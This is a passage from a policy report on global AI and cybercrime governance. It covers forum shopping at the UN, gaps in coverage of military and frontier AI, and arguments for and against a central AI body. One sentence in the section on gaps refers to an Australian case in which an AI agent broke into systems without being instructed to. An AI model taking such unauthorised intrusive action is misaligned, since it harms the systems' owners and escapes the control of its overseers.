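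Russia's approach to each forum closely matches the voting rules and its level of support. It took the cybercrime treaty, and then its AI resolution in November 2026, to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In the Global Mechanism and the weapons talks, where it has less support, it insists on consensus. Its opponents also favour the rules that suit their aims. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons threaten to leave the weapons convention because its consensus rule blocks them, while Western governments value consensus in the Global Mechanism because it prevents Russia from launching treaty talks.

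Powerful states have an advantage at this. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful moves. Russia's experience shows that a government with fewer allies can win a new forum, but that controlling the content is harder. Russia got its UN cybercrime treaty, but the treaty's core offences and investigative powers follow the Budapest Convention, which Russia had wanted to replace.

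Whether forum shopping does harm depends on its results. The UN's two rival groups on state hacking duplicated work from 2019 to 2021, but the permanent forum that followed kept the open membership of the Russian-backed group and much of the structure France had proposed. The competition seems to have produced a better design than either side's first choice. By contrast, moving talks on autonomous weapons to another forum could produce a stronger text that the main manufacturers ignore.

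AI negotiations may split further into separate channels. If the Global Dialogue produces little in May 2027, China could take more of its proposals to Shanghai, and the United States could rely on direct talks with Beijing, in which most other countries would have no say.

### What falls between the forums?

Nearly all the forums touch on frontier models that can break into computer networks, but none sets binding limits on how a company trains such a model. The Budapest Convention covers a criminal who uses the model to hack someone. The Global Mechanism discusses it as a threat. The AI convention, if it were in force, would mostly apply after the company made the model available. The incident channel would help only after an incident. The Australian case showed another gap, since nobody had to warn Australia when an agent broke in without being instructed to.

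The forums leave military AI largely uncovered. Governments excluded it from the AI convention and from the work of the UN's Panel and Dialogue. The weapons talks cover only systems that select and attack targets themselves, not software that recommends targets to an officer. The summits on military AI discuss such software, but they have lost the support of the United States and China, so no dedicated forum for it includes all the major powers.

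About 110 UN members have not joined the Budapest Convention. Until the UN convention enters into force, police who need evidence from these countries must use a regional or bilateral agreement, if there is one, or ask for voluntary help.

Participation in AI talks is just as uneven. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that although there are many initiatives, only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important ones. Regional forums fill some of the gap. *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (Bennett School, 2025) reports that regional forums representing 62% of the world economy have taken a practical, flexible approach. That figure measures the size of their members' economies and gives little indication of whether the forums could control a dangerous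 model.

### Would one central body work better?

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004, in a study of plant genetic resources. It means a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same broad issue, with none in charge of the others. Seeds, for example, came under separate agreements on farming, trade and biodiversity.

Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would follow this pattern instead of getting a single institution, and so far it has. Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026) describes various new, partly overlapping arrangements. An earlier study by Geith and two colleagues, summarised by Guey and colleagues, examined more than 100 institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with little division of labour.

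Supporters of a central body can point to cases where separate institutions worked against one another. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, so this worked against climate policy until the parties amended the protocol. Cihon and colleagues contrast this with trade, where the WTO gave its members common rules and influenced environmental treaties. A single body would also save small countries money, because they would attend fewer meetings and write fewer reports.

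Speed is the main argument on the other side. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, which is about as long as OpenAI has existed. Larger memberships also slow talks down. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

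A central body would also face a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later withdrew. A central body can also be fragile, because companies need to influence only one institution and a public failure could discredit later attempts. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a summary of a book by Maas, adds that many approaches to governing AI will be too static unless they adapt to changes in technology, law and politics.

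Much of the recent work favours improving the existing patchwork of forums. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argued in 2025 for expanding the distributed system instead of consolidating it, and its later work on anchors and hooks suggests that the parts can fit together without identical rules. This is convincing for matters such as company reporting, but less so for limits on AI training, because a developer could move to a country with looser rules.

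Cihon and colleagues proposed judging a patchwork of agreements and forums by whether its rules conflict, whether its institutions coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without outside pressure. As of late 2026, the treaties conflict little in law, and coordination has improved in places, most clearly when the UN merged its cyber talks. But AI-enabled cyber warfare and very advanced AI still lack clear legal coverage, as they did when Cihon and colleagues listed them among the gaps in 2020.

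That last result is a good reason to want a more central body, but a new institution would not by itself make the United States and China accept limits. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the WTO and similar bodies may have succeeded because the United States backed them. They also suggest that a central body could work if it were well designed and covered a coherent set of issues. A joint office through which the United States and China checked each other's largest training runs would fit that description much better than a world AI organisation responsible for everything from child safety to weapons.
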